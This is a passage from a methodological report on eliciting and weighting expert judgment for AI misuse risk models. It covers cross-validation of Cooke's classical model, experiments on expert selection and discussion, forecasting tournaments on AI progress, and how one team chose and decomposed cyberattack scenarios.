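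This is a weak test, because the analyst chose the weights to do well on those same questions. Comparing the panel's answers with the true answers to the questions of interest would be more convincing, but panels are usually convened because the true answers are unavailable, and they seldom become available later. Colson and Cooke know of later observations for only two of the 45 early studies and none of the 33.

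Researchers therefore use cross-validation. They split the seed questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set, on which they score the combined answer. With ten seed questions, an analyst can calculate weights from eight and test them on the other two, repeat this for all 45 pairs of test questions, and average the results. A larger training set makes the weights more stable but leaves fewer questions for comparing the two methods. Colson and Cooke chose to use 80% of the questions for training.

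With this split, performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of at least 26 wins would be 0.001. For the full set of 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues report 42 wins, and the corresponding probability is about 1.8 in ten million. The 2019 working paper gives a probability about fifteen times smaller, but a direct calculation confirms the published figure.

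Even the published figure probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because it was calculated as if the 49 panels were independent trials. No expert sat on more than one panel, but eight panels judged grants for child health insurance or childhood obesity, and four judged future antibiotic resistance in different European countries. A method that works well for one of these panels is likely to work well for the others on the same topic.

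The choice of 80% also matters somewhat. With other training sizes, from 10% to 90% of the questions, performance weighting won in 19 to 26 of the 33 panels. The average across all sizes was 23 wins, and the probability of doing at least that well by luck is 0.018. Performance weighting therefore seems to have an advantage on the combined score, but that advantage is less certain than the smallest p-values alone would indicate.

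### What the narrower ranges cost

Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting because its distributions were narrower, but it was less statistically accurate. Across the 49 panels, its average statistical accuracy in cross-validation was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly accurate forecaster would average about 0.5. In the 33 panels, performance weighting was about twice as informative as equal weighting, which Cooke and colleagues equate with 90% ranges roughly half as wide.

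In the combined score, doubling informativeness offsets halving statistical accuracy. This trade-off may suit a manager who has to choose between two ordinary policies and can't do much with a very wide range. It is less suitable for a panel on catastrophic risk, where the decision may depend on the part of the distribution that the weights cut off.

In the quiz league, the expected extra loss can depend heavily on how the committee weights the experts. Ruth, Lewis and Dev expected a chatbot to bring 10, 20 and 900 extra cheats, which gave an expected extra loss of £2,480 with equal weights. If the committee weights them by their seed scores and drops anyone below 0.05, Dev's estimate is excluded and the expected extra loss falls to about £106. Dev's poor score is a reason to doubt his estimate, but he may also have noticed something about chatbots that the other two missed, and ten questions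 about past seasons can't show whether he did.

Performance weighting helps most when the panel contains a very good expert. Across the 49 panels, its combined score was typically 1.63 times that of equal weighting. The ratio was 2.1 in panels whose best expert scored above 0.5 for statistical accuracy and 1.2 in the others. The number of experts and the number of seed questions made less difference.

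Performance weighting can also make results worse. In a panel on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, it scored much higher than equal weighting in-sample but lower in cross-validation at every training size. With the 80% split, its score was less than half that of equal weighting. Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst who sees this pattern might choose equal weights for that panel. The same precaution would be sensible for AI panels and requires no further work from the experts.

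### Forecasts as single numbers

The classical model doesn't reward experts for putting their medians close to the truth, but Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting still produced more accurate medians. The plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted pool.

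The journal version describes these results as error reductions of 46% and 65%, but ratios of 1.46 and 1.65 correspond to reductions of 32% and 39%. The working paper gives improvements of 29% and 58%, calculated in the same way from slightly different ratios. Most of the gain comes from combining whole distributions before taking the median. Switching from equal to performance weights then reduces the typical error by about another 12%.

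At the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef contained salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but combining their distributions before taking the median gave a result close to 200 for both pools.

These comparisons reuse the questions that determined the weights. Eggstaff and colleagues cross-validated the early studies and found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of out-of-sample predictions. The 75 million predictions came from only 62 sets of seed questions, so their number adds little to the evidence.

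### The dispute over leaving out one question

Robert Clemen was the first to test how well performance weights do on unseen questions. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same method to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting. When they extended the analysis to 40 studies, they found no significant difference.

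In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) replies that leaving out a question biases the validation against performance weighting, because it raises the weight of whoever answered that question badly. Suppose Ruth says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, Lewis says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. If each person's weight is proportional to the probability they gave to these results, the two get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%.

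The analyst now leaves out one tail. The other nine tosses favour Ruth by four to one, so the combined probability of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The missing tail therefore gets a probability of only 0.32. Leaving out a head shifts the weight to Lewis in the same way. Over all ten tosses, the likelihood of the results is about 1% of what it would be with the original weights.

The example is extreme, since the two forecasters tie exactly and the weights are simpler than those of the classical model. But real weights can also change a lot when one question is removed. In a panel on how pollutants disperse in the atmosphere, one expert's weight ranged from 0.41 to 1 depending on which of the 23 seed questions was removed. Colson and Cooke also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those of the original studies, which makes the null result harder to trust.

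Leaving out two questions in ten must cause some of the same bias. If Cooke is right about it, the later cross-validations also understate the advantage of performance weighting. Other ways of splitting the questions have given broadly similar results:

| Studies | How the analysts tested the weights | Wins for performance weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 14 early studies | Leaving out one question at a time | 9 of 14 |
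| 13 early studies with at least 16 seed questions | Using each half to predict the other | 20 of 26 |
| 62 sets of seed questions, mostly early | Every possible split | 45 of 62 |
| 33 later studies | 80% for training | 26 of 33 |
| 49 later studies, including the 33 | 80% for training | 42 of 49 |

Cooke invented the classical model and co-wrote three of the five analyses, but Clemen, a critic, also found more wins than losses for performance weighting. There is still no agreed method for out-of-sample validation, and Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues (2014) concede in *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* that nobody knows the best way to do it.

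### Whether experts really differ

Another criticism is that differences between experts' scores may be mostly noise, since an expert may be tired, distracted or unlucky with the choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues attribute this concern to Kevin Wilson and to Robert Winkler and colleagues. Bolger and Rowe's calculation of how many judgments it takes to detect a small difference in calibration also supports it.

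Cooke replies that real differences are usually much larger, but his simulations only partly support this. He considers a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. With ten seed questions, this expert still has a 46% chance of passing the 5% test and a 14% chance of outscoring someone who is perfectly accurate. With five questions, the chance of outscoring that person rises to 24%.

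Cooke and colleagues answer the broader criticism with a shuffling test. For each seed question, they randomly reassign the panel's answers among the experts, so that each shuffled "expert" has a mixture of different people's answers. They score the shuffled panel and repeat this 1,000 times. If experts differ only by luck, the real panel's scores should look like those of a typical shuffled panel. If some experts are consistently better than others, the real panel will have more extreme scores, because shuffling mixes the better experts' answers with worse ones.

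In 20 of the 49 real panels, the average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would typically produce two or three such panels, and the probability of it producing 20 or more is less than one in a trillion. This is good evidence that experts differ in some lasting way, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

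The test was also better at revealing bad experts than good ones, because shuffling reproduced the lowest scores in the real panels less easily than the highest. This seems to be stronger support for removing the worst experts than for picking out a single best one.

Cooke and colleagues go further, arguing that if luck can't explain the differences between experts' performance, equal weighting can't be as good as performance weighting. This doesn't follow, because experts may really differ even if ten questions are too few to measure by how much. The weights could then add more error than they remove. Only a direct comparison of the two methods, such as cross-validation, can show whether performance weighting is better.

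The 2018 ice-sheet panel shows how unreliable the weights can be for a single panel. Its 16 seed questions allow 560 training sets of 13. Eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one of these sets. Seven of them had weights that ranged from zero to one, so each received all the weight in at least one set and none in another. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method but not any particular set of weights.

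Optimising the cutoff causes much of this instability. In 15 of the 33 panels, it gave all the weight to one person. In the carp panel, that person was the most statistically accurate expert, whose combined score was 0.65, although another expert scored 0.68. A cutoff removes experts only in order of statistical accuracy, so keeping the higher-scoring expert would have meant keeping everyone who was more accurate, and that group of five would have scored 0.36.

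### Seed questions with a common cause

The classical model assumes that seed questions are independent, but often they are not. For example, organisers may ask for the same quantity in several regions or years, so a single surprise can make many answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examines how much this dependence distorts calibration scores.

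The model counts a surprise shared across questions as several separate surprises, so well-calibrated experts look worse than they are. In Calleo's simulations, the experts' probabilities were exactly right, so about 5% of the experts should have failed a test at the 5% level. With the strongest dependence he considered, 14% failed with ten seed questions, 39% with 30, and 68% with 100. The failure rate rose because the model counted each added question as new evidence, although it mostly repeated the evidence from earlier ones.

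Calleo measures the problem with a design effect, which is the number of seed questions divided by the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. The simplest correction is to divide an expert's test statistic, 2N·I(s,p), by the design effect before calculating the p-value. Existing software has a setting for this, but until now analysts had no principled way to choose its value.

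If the quiz league's ten seed questions all came from one unusual season and carried only as much information as five independent questions, the design effect would be 2. Dev's statistic would then fall from 15.01 to 7.5, and his statistical accuracy would rise from 0.0018 to 0.057. That is above the 0.05 cutoff, so he would get about 3% of the weight, which would raise the expected extra loss from about £106 to about £360.

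Calleo also rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies. On the usual score, 75% failed the 5% test. With an assumed design effect of 1.5, 61% failed, and with 2, 53% failed. Dependence could explain some of the poor results in the Delft data, but on these assumptions most experts would still fail. Even a design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5% of the weight in 29% of the studies.

The distortion is largest for less informed experts, because the shared surprise affects more of their answers. In one simulation with 20 seed questions and strong dependence, about 26% of well-calibrated generalists failed under the usual score, compared with about 9% under the corrected score. Organisers of a panel that mixes specialists with generalists might therefore wrongly conclude that the generalists are bad at judging uncertainty.

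Correcting the scores doesn't necessarily improve the combined forecast. In the simulations, the corrected weights did about as well as the usual ones or slightly worse, because the usual score's excessive penalties fell mostly on experts who deserved some penalty. The cutoff made a bigger difference. Compared with equal weighting, performance weights reduced the error on new questions by 13 to 19% without an optimised cutoff, but by little or nothing with one. On this evidence, an organiser who wants to use performance weights would do better not to optimise the cutoff.

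Dependence also affects the earlier tests. In cross-validation, if related questions end up in both the training and test sets, experts who happened to be right about one shared event will score well on both. This bias favours performance weighting, whereas the one Cooke identified works against it, and nobody has shown which is larger. Calleo recommends keeping related questions together when splitting the data, which the published cross-validations did not do. The shuffling test has a similar weakness, because an expert who is wrong about one shared cause will look consistently bad on every question it affects.

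The correction is imperfect because the analyst has only one set of true values and so can't fully separate a shock that surprised everybody from a bias that all the experts share. The size of the correction also depends on which questions the analyst treats as related. Calleo suggests recording the region, period and type of quantity for each seed question, and reporting how the scores change under different assumptions.

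### From seed questions to AI misuse

A few of the panels dealt with subjects close to AI misuse. One, which had 12 seed questions, judged how people respond to different doses of bioterror agents. In cross-validation, performance weighting scored twice as high as equal weighting on this panel and 1.3 times as high on a panel about terrorism. However, even the terrorism expert with the highest combined score had a statistical accuracy of only 0.02. These panels show that organisers can find seed questions in sensitive fields, but they don't show that any expert in such a field will answer them well.

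The panel on political violence gives more reason for caution. Its 21 seed questions covered terrorist attacks, insurgencies and deadly conflicts in different regions and periods. All 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001. Calleo estimates that the questions provided only as much information as about 11 independent ones, but after his correction the best expert still scored only 0.047 and nobody else exceeded 0.01. The usual weighting still gave this expert 98% of the total weight. Performance weighting can only rank panel members against each other, so a high weight doesn't mean that an expert is reliable.

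In a second panel, on terrorism and conflict, one of the eight experts passed the test on the usual score. Another expert's score rose from 0.015 to 0.079 after the correction, but to only 0.043 or 0.017 under other plausible assumptions about which questions were related. An organiser therefore can't say with any confidence whether that expert is well calibrated.

Seed scores are useful only if they predict how well experts answer the questions of interest. Colson and Cooke say that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field, which supports Hanea and Nane's advice to take seed questions from that field. For unprecedented misuse of AI, even seed questions from the expert's field may not closely resemble the questions of interest.

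A study of the Great Lakes faced a similar difficulty. The organisers asked nine experts about fish catches, spending on sport fishing and other quantities for 2006, which official reports later revealed. They also asked what these quantities would have been if ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes. The experts' statistical accuracy on the 2006 seed questions ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion, which separated those who understood the lakes as they were from those who were badly overconfident. Nobody could check the answers about lakes without invasive species. Estimates of uplift have the same problem, because they compare a world with an AI system to a world without it, and at most one of these will happen.

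Colson and Cooke give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an example of the kind of question that best suits expert judgment. Scientists could measure it in principle but not in practice, and they may have related measurements from other species. Colson and Cooke add, citing Granger Morgan, that there may be no predictive expertise to find when an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour.

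The parts of an AI risk model differ considerably by this standard. The chance that a novice using a given AI model completes one step of a task is rather like toxicity, because researchers could run a trial of a harmless equivalent. Unpublished results from similar trials would make good seed questions. The number of people who will attempt an attack depends on their decisions, and experts may have no comparable record to learn from. Seed scores might justify weighting experts' estimates of the novice's chance of success, but they give little reason to weight the same experts' estimates of the number of attackers. Equal weights would at least preserve the full range of disagreement about that number.

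## Experiments on choosing, training and grouping experts

Organisers usually have to invite experts before they can score them, so they choose by qualifications, experience and reputation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether these predict accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 people in fields such as epidemiology, quarantine and weed ecology. After introducing themselves, participants each privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on a test of five to ten factual questions from their field.

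### Reputation and accuracy

The participants largely agreed on who would do well. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with the average rating from their peers. They agreed closely even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard each other speak for about a minute. More experienced people got higher ratings in every workshop.

But the ratings did not reliably predict who was right. The correlation between peer rating and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the participants discussed the questions, and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards. A negative correlation means that people with higher ratings tended to make smaller errors. None was statistically significant.

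Reputation may still be of some use in predicting accuracy. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, so a single workshop could easily miss a modest effect. The average correlation across the six workshops, with more weight on the larger ones, is about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after it, both just short of significance. Even if this effect is real, reputation explains less than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

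The scoring may also have hidden some differences. Burgman and colleagues rescaled each question so that the lowest and highest values became 0 and 1, so one wild answer makes everyone else look about equally good. Hemming and colleagues used the same measure in their test of the IDEA protocol on the Great Barrier Reef, where one person's first estimate of starfish density was 60 and the truth was 0.14. On that question, an answer of 4 would be nearly thirty times too high, yet its error would be less than 0.03, out of a maximum of about 0.3.

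The reef study, which had 76 participants, also found reputation unhelpful. Accuracy did not clearly differ by age, employer, title, nationality or previous experience advising on the reef. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge correlated only weakly with error (−0.01 to −0.17, depending on the subject). Peers had recommended 13 participants as experts and six as novices. The two groups' scores overlapped a good deal, and nobody had recommended the most accurate and best-calibrated participants.

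Hemming and colleagues did find that women's 80% ranges contained the truth 81% of the time and men's only 61%, though women's ranges were somewhat wider. Men were twice as likely as women to be recommended as experts by their peers. The study compared so many attributes that one could easily stand out by chance, but earlier research has also found men more overconfident on average. An organiser who relies on peer recommendations may therefore be selecting for confidence.

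Credentials seem more useful for setting a minimum standard. In the reef study, people who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than those who had published none, but further publications made no difference. McAndrew and colleagues report that past studies generally find experts more accurate than novices, although large crowds of novices can rival them. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that formal qualifications and confidence were associated with more accurate diagnoses, but years of experience were not. However, diagnosing a wound is a different skill from forecasting.

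Experience helps most when people quickly find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Specialists in AI misuse rarely get such feedback, so they may learn little from their years in the field about how far to trust their own estimates. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify accurate people is to test them. Only one of the 124 people who came to the workshops refused to let the researchers use their answers, so eminent people may be less likely to object to testing than organisers fear.

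### Training, teams and track records

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, tested people on a much larger scale. It won a forecasting tournament run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Forecasters gave probabilities for newsworthy events, mostly in world politics. Cooke (Resources, 2016) says the project drew on more than 3,000 people and picked out the top 2%. It called them superforecasters, a word that now means generalists chosen for their record of accurate forecasts.

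The project also ran randomised experiments. A probability lesson that took less than an hour improved forecasters' scores by 6 to 11%, and people in teams did better than people working alone. The superforecasters stayed ahead in later years, which suggests that their early success wasn't just luck. But the project also put them in teams with one another, which may have contributed to their lead.

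A short lesson would be easy to add to a panel on AI risk. Selecting the top 2% by track record would be harder, because such selection needs many candidates and long records. Cooke points out that technical panels usually have about ten carefully chosen specialists, without thousands of candidates or years of data on each. An organiser could recruit people who have already done well in a tournament, but they would be generalists with a record on a different kind of question.

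The tournament used the Brier score, which is the quadratic rule that Cooke criticises. He still thinks that both traditions support measuring performance and giving better performers more weight. A team using an "Australian Delphi" method, developed by Burgman, reportedly did well in the same tournament with a small fraction of Tetlock's resources, but the organisers had not released the data when Cooke wrote.

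### Estimates before and after discussion

In all six of Burgman's workshops, the participants' average accuracy improved after they saw and discussed each other's answers. In a workshop of 13 frog ecologists, several of the most experienced people improved the most. The better-regarded people were slightly less accurate than the others before the discussion and more accurate afterwards. Perhaps they knew the subject but had at first misread the questions, though 13 people are too few to be sure.

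Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average was usually at least as accurate as its most highly regarded member. This comparison favors the group because it uses the group's answers from after the discussion but that member's answers from before it. Part of the group's advantage may therefore come from discussion rather than averaging.

The reef study allows a fairer comparison. Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned participants to eight groups, which made forecasts about the reef by email. Of the 76 participants, 58 completed both rounds, leaving five to nine in each group. Thirteen of the 14 questions could be scored.

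| Median error (lower is better) | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Groups of five to nine | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| All 58 people averaged together | 0.030 | 0.029 |

Averaging and discussion both reduced error, and averaging reduced it slightly more. A typical participant's first answers had an error of 0.042. Averaging them with a few other people's first answers reduced this to 0.032, while ten days of discussion reduced it to 0.035. Discussion also improved the typical group's 80% ranges, which contained the truth 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards.

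Participants showed little sign of groupthink. The typical participant changed only three of 13 best guesses, and about two-thirds of the changes were improvements. Of the 44 people who changed any best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. Only about half of the changes to the group averages were improvements, since usually just one or two members had revised an answer.

However, the reef study had no control group, so participants might have improved just by thinking about the questions a second time. In two of Burgman's workshops, half of the participants saw the others' answers but did not discuss them. Leaving these people out made no important difference to the results, but the paper does not compare their improvement with that of the participants who did discuss the answers. So neither study separates the effect of discussion from the effect of seeing others' answers.

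In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared the Delphi method with other ways of combining judgments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate individuals' answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures. Many of the experiments used students or simplified versions of the method, so they are better evidence for structured procedures in general than for using Delphi with specialists.

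How the facilitator runs the discussion probably matters. Hemming and colleagues cite studies in which discussion led to groupthink and overconfidence, and others in which it made people more accurate. They suggest that discussion helps when, as in IDEA, the aim is not to reach agreement. This seems plausible, but they inferred it from comparing different studies and did not test it directly.

### Panel size and diversity

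Averaging all 58 people in the reef study gave no better results than a typical group of five to nine. Correlated errors could explain this, because with a correlation of 0.5, going from seven experts to 58 would reduce the typical error of the average by only about 6%. Hemming and colleagues cite other work that found little benefit beyond five to 12 people. They recommend recruiting 10 to 12, because about a quarter of their participants dropped out after the first round. They also advise leaving out the answers of anyone who withdraws, since keeping the first-round answers of those who had left made the groups slightly less accurate.

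These results concern how accurately experts estimate answers to questions that have already been written. A panel that chooses threat scenarios also has to think of them, and seven people who estimate quantities well may all overlook the same route to harm. A larger panel might therefore be worthwhile for generating scenarios, even if it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

There is less evidence about diversity. Hemming and colleagues recruited widely and then formed groups at random, so they did not compare diverse groups with uniform ones. The main arguments for diversity are the finding that credentials predict accuracy poorly, so strict entry requirements exclude good judges, and the theory that people with different sources of evidence make different mistakes. These are reasons to recruit broadly, but they do not show how much accuracy a panel would gain.

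### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared 80 experts with 89 superforecasters, from June to October 2022. Participants answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, first alone and then in teams. The teams wrote down their best arguments for high and low estimates.

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

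Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it was no better than extending the trend. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, an organiser could easily score both methods alongside the experts on any set of seed questions to see whether the experts are more accurate.

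Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and to an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
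| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but these tests are not independent, because fast general progress in AI would raise every score at once. On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the true figure was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so it is hard to tell whether the AI experts knew more about AI or were more optimistic about technology.

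The organisers excluded one subject from the main tournament, the risk that an engineered or natural pathogen would cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. Bridget Williams, in an account written with the institute, explains that they worried that participants who discussed these questions and wrote down their reasoning might produce information hazards, meaning information that could help somebody cause harm. The organisers instead asked only for probabilities, in surveys before and after the tournament.

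This precaution made the answers harder to interpret. Experts on biological risk generally expected more deaths from pathogens, especially engineered ones, than superforecasters did. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific causes, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each cause, or that the experts may have had other causes in mind. Written reasons might have shown which explanation was right. Panels on AI and biology face the same trade-off, and one compromise would be to collect reasons but restrict who can read them.

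The organisers also used the label "expert" broadly. The biological group had only 14 members, eight of them graduate students, and the organisers recruited some participants through organisations concerned with existential risk. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. Williams warns against treating them as representative of the field.

### Later forecasts of AI progress

The website AI Digest asked volunteers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded. Most came through social media or a newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their answers with what happened. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional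 hacking competitions. The best score was 35% at the start, the median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%.

Some people who explained their forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, had not extended the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny. The highest published score depends partly on what companies choose to publish, so someone can forecast it poorly without having misjudged the technology.

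The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. Forecasters gave a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Both happened. A 30% forecast for something that happens is not a large error by itself, but many of the explanations wrongly doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. Capability evaluations require a similar judgment, and this group underestimated the models even though it expected rapid progress in AI.

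The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys specialists, superforecasters and the public. The panel has published few forecasts that can be checked against outcomes yet. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides an early check. In a survey that opened on 20 April, panellists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. By 8 May a model had reached 3.1 hours, which was most of the rise they had expected for the whole year.

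Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Company leaders have commercial reasons for optimism, so their success in a period of fast progress is weak evidence of good judgment. But superforecasters' errors on AI from 2022 onward have mostly been underestimates. A panel that includes them for their skill with probabilities should probably also give them recent data on AI trends, at least after the first round of estimates.

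### From world news to rare attacks

Forecasters of world politics can answer hundreds of questions and soon learn the results. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

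Threat scenarios differ from most of these questions in ways the experiments did not test. Starfish do not respond to forecasts, but attackers may change their plans when a defender closes off a route, so an estimate that was right when given could be wrong once people act on it. The experts who know how attackers adapt may not be the ones who score best on questions about stable quantities.

The rarity of disasters is an even harder problem. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 independent disasters a 1% chance, and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none happens, the results favour the second forecaster by only about 1.5 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 300 such questions, all without a disaster. Ordinary forecasting records are therefore very weak evidence about who is right on catastrophic risks.

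The 2022 tournament had a disagreement of about this size. The biological experts who completed the final survey gave a median estimate of 1.01% for the chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100, while the superforecasters' median was 0.012%. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so it could not use accuracy scores to choose between the two groups.

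Tetlock and colleagues (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, accept that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, which they call reciprocal scoring. This gives people a reason to think carefully about questions that nobody can check for decades, but it also rewards them for predicting a shared mistake. For example, a participant in 2022 who correctly guessed that superforecasters would put the chance of an AI gold medal by 2025 at about 2% would have scored well, even though the 2% forecast itself was badly wrong.

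## Published accounts of how experts chose scenarios and wrote tests

In the forecasting experiments, experts answered questions that others had written. Capability evaluations also need experts earlier, to decide which attacks to study and what to put in the tests. This work is harder to check because there is no correct list of scenarios to compare theirs with.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

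SaferAI's cyber work started from three existing lists: RAND's five levels of hacking operation (from amateurs to the most capable states), the critical sectors named by the American and British governments, and Google DeepMind's seven types of attack. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations, which corresponds to 5 levels, 16 sectors and 7 attack types. Public lists make it easier for others to repeat or dispute the selection.

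In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) narrowed their list to nine scenarios. They grouped the sectors into four kinds of target, applied the criteria described earlier (history, plausibility and the help they expected from AI), and removed near-duplicates. The criteria ruled out hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, for example. Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds reviewed the list with them several times.

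The team also had to rewrite the attack types. Phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack, so the team consulted specialists and described fuller sequences. The final nine therefore result from rewriting as well as from narrowing down the original 560.

| Level of attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (amateur) | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and email fraud |
| 2 | Organisations with money or data | Data theft and extortion |
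| 2 | Organisations with money or data | Gaining access to networks to sell it on |
| 3 | Organisations with money or data | Denial of service |
| 3 | Small and large businesses (two scenarios) | Ransomware |
| 4 | Small and large infrastructure sites (two scenarios) | Sabotage |
| 5 (leading states) | Targets of interest to states | Espionage |

The paired scenarios let the team examine whether AI helps attackers take on bigger, better-defended targets. But six of the nine scenarios involve organisations with money or data, and none involves transport and emergency services, the fourth kind of target.

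The team later estimated that the AI models of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This proportion can't be generalized to all cyberattacks, because the team had picked attacks that it expected AI to make easier.

Murray and colleagues accept that their method favours attacks that have been common in the past. Experts told them that AI might produce entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles. Murray and colleagues argue that such attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That may be reasonable for one year, but somebody would have to make this argument again each year, and it gets weaker as models improve.

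### How finely to divide an attack

Dividing an attack into small steps helps show which step holds attackers back, and so where a new defence or test would be most useful. But it can make the overall estimate worse, particularly when experts imagine different routes.

Suppose the quiz league divides cheating into two steps, looking at a phone unnoticed and finding the answer in time. Ruth imagines someone holding a phone under the table, and puts the chance of success at 20% for the first step and 90% for the second. Lewis imagines someone slipping off to the toilet, and gives 90% and 20%. Both think a cheat succeeds 18% of the time. If the organiser averages their answers for each step and then multiplies the averages, the result is 55% × 55%, or about 30%.

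SaferAI's calculation avoids this mistake by simulating the attack many times and taking all the numbers in each simulation from one expert. Ruth's two answers are therefore used together, and the result is 18%. This method doesn't help if one expert imagines different routes at different steps.

Modellers may also leave out routes. An expert who judges an attack as a whole can allow for methods that nobody has listed, but a calculation based on listed routes assigns the others a probability of zero. Risk analysts often add a "leak" term to cover unlisted routes, but Murray and colleagues omitted it for simplicity. Small errors also build up over many steps. If the right figure for each of twelve steps is 95% and the experts say 90%, the estimate for the whole attack is 28% instead of 54%.

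The team has rules meant to limit these errors. The modellers keep dividing until an expert could reasonably estimate each piece. They leave out steps an attack doesn't need and avoid counting the same obstacle twice. They stop dividing if choosing the pieces would add more error than the division removes, which typically happens when there are data on how often attackers succeed but not on how they do it.

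For the cyber scenarios, the team used ATT&CK, a public catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 broad aims and many specific techniques. A scenario includes an aim only if failing at it would stop the attack. The team had also considered mapping every route through one typical computer network, but decided that no single network could represent a whole class of targets and that the map would need far too many estimates.

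The team divides an aim into techniques only if tests would measure AI's help with each one differently. It doesn't divide aims that attackers almost always achieve, because dividing them would barely change the result. It also leaves an aim whole when nobody knows how the attacker would go about it, which is common with state operations.

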